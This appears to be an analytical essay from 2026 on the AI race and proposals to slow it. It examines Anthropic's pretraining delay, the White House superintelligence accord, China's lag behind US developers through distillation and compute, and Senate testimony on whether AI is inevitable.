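President Trump called the demand for guardrails a "SICK conspiracy" that would benefit only China, according to The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?*. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that he said America was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Most arguments for racing depend on this assumption that there will be a decisive winner, but Trump offered no evidence for it.

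The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions aimed at containing China. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of fearmongering and malicious competition. Amodei had given them some grounds for these criticisms, since he also wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. An American proposal to slow down while staying ahead gives Chinese officials little reason to believe America wants mutual restraint.

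On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it does little to reassure a company that fears its rivals will cheat. It was still a small concession from the president, who had rejected guardrails two weeks earlier.

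Companies kept releasing models throughout. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini Neon had followed by late November.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, in which he revealed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. He said the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning that it would act as people intend. He added that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

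This delay is the best evidence of restraint from these months, because it came before any accident and affected the next generation of models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's February policy, as reported, would not have required it to pause with so small a lead.

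The delay was also only partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time. However, Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees as well.

At the doubled pace METR had estimated, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 104 weeks. If it lost six weeks completely, it would still make 92 weeks' worth. A company can therefore progress more slowly than it could have and still be much faster than before.

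Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. A false statement there would have carried legal risk, so some delay probably took place. Sceptics still doubt that anyone outside the company can confirm it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining begins.

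The share sale, which raised about 81 billion dollars, also gave Anthropic a motive for publicity. Its shares had begun trading on 19 November, and the entrepreneur Brian Roemmele had already accused the AI companies of using safety warnings to sell themselves to investors. On the day of the second essay the shares rose 15.9 per cent, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so nobody can say how much the essay contributed, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. Anthropic had listed such a delay among the risks in its prospectus and warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

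The restraint would still have some value as evidence if its motive were commercial. If customers and investors reward a company for being careful, competition itself favours some caution, and the company might lose nothing by delaying a model. But it would probably stop being careful in this way once the reward ended.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself without human guidance. Amodei wants American law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. The race models would lead us to expect this difference, since a company that values safety but fears being overtaken would accept a longer wait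 if its competitors had to wait too.

His other proposals include mandatory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a ban on training or releasing models above certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match. Congress has passed none of these, though Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing.

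Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed an adjustable limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, to be raised as safety methods improve. It added that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). OpenAI has also published figures for how well its basic models predict text and suggested that developers use this as a common measure of speed. Such a measure could matter more than another statement of principle, since companies cannot keep to a speed limit without an agreed way to measure speed.

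### Who could break a slowdown

Borretti questions whether AI development can be inevitable when it is so centralised. He points out that even North Korea could build nuclear weapons, but only the United States and China are in the race for advanced AI. If two or three American companies slowed down together, no newcomer could immediately replace them at the frontier, because hardly anyone else has the money or the staff. Borretti also thinks these companies have too little political power to resist regulation. That seems too hopeful, since *The Guardian*, as quoted in The Week, observed that earlier AI bills had wilted under well-financed corporate lobbying.

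Chinese models are not far behind, however. Epoch found that they trail the best American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds perhaps two months to that estimate, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for a while before release. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and their developers cannot take them back.

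ChinaTalk disputes the common fear that China would keep its pace and take the lead if America slowed down. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another to avoid the wind. They train their models on the answers of American models (a practice called distillation), buy training materials later at lower prices, and use methods that others have already proved. ChinaTalk argues that they would lose some of these advantages if American developers slowed down.

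The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. If the American companies gave up half their computing power, the 13-month lead would shrink to a little under 10 months, because 16 is four doublings and each halving would remove about a quarter of the lead. If distillation still removed 6.5 months, about three would remain.

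On these figures, American companies could slow down considerably without an agreement with China, but they would have little room for error. The estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese companies rests on little evidence. It may also be out of date, because Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Defences that effective would lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a slowdown. But Chinese companies would also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

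If American companies stopped completely, they would lose their lead much faster. Chinese companies could keep learning from models already released, and might reach today's American level in roughly seven months, or 13 if copying stopped working. The pauses of 2026 were much shorter, lasting between 11 days and a couple of months. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up most or all of the lead unless Chinese companies slowed down as well.

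For the next few months, other American companies are more likely to break a slowdown than Chinese ones. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* therefore argues that a rule covering only American developers would still reduce racing, though it would let Chinese companies automate their research without limits. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic rules would also slow China, because its companies would have less capable American models to learn from. The small number of companies Borretti describes makes a first agreement among American developers feasible, but China's short lag limits how long that agreement would be useful on its own.

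### Whether belief in inevitability creates the pressure

Borretti suspects that many people race because they think somebody is bound to build ASI. In his account, an executive who believes this concludes that his company should build it first and build it well, and a security official concludes that America must beat China. Even people who work on AI safety, in his view, try to make ASI go well and never consider preventing it. This is plausible, but Borretti argues from how such people would reason and gives little evidence that they held this belief before they decided to race or to work on safety.

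Senate hearings provide some evidence that the belief that AI is inevitable is common. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages of one to six lines into themes and looked for ideas about AI that witnesses and senators shared. Three stood out: AI will bring tremendous benefits, it is inevitable, and American companies must build it to protect American values.

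William Dally of NVIDIA told the senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, an image Senator Cory Booker had used at an earlier hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the pause that some experts had asked for in 2023, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush in which everyone was after the gold and few law enforcers were there to stop them.

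Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to regard laws that would slow AI as unfeasible, but the quotation supports a weaker reading. Blumenthal predicted that a pause would not happen and blamed the lack of rules, which is also an argument for making some. Despite his doubts about a pause, he evidently still wanted regulation. In September 2023, less than two months after that hearing, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a licence from an independent body.

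The study has other limits. Leach worked alone and presents representative quotations but does not report how often each idea came up. Leach gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. The witnesses came largely from the technology industry, and people who sell AI have a reason to call it unstoppable. Two other witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

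Leach notices an inconsistency in the industry's testimony to the senators. Its representatives described AI as inevitable but also as so delicate that strict rules could stifle it. Both can be true only if they mean that AI is inevitable somewhere in the world and that American rules would determine where. In that case, they were making a claim about who would win a race, and the inevitability of AI is not evidence for that claim.

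In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and another pollster's wording might have produced different figures. The institute also asked people what they wanted, not what they expected, so the results don't show how many think ASI is inevitable. But with so little support for fast, unregulated development, pressure from voters is unlikely to explain the race.

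Evidence that the belief changes decisions is harder to find. The best example is Anthropic's policy change in February, which made the company's willingness to pause depend on its lead over competitors. That shows the effect of expecting rivals to continue, which is a narrower belief than thinking nobody can ever prevent ASI. A developer could expect its competitors to race this year and still think governments could stop them all in five years.

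Amodei's second essay shows that believing AI development can't be stopped doesn't always keep a developer from slowing down. He announced a delay in it, while still calling stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI said on the same day that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future to get it, though neither company has had to keep such a promise.
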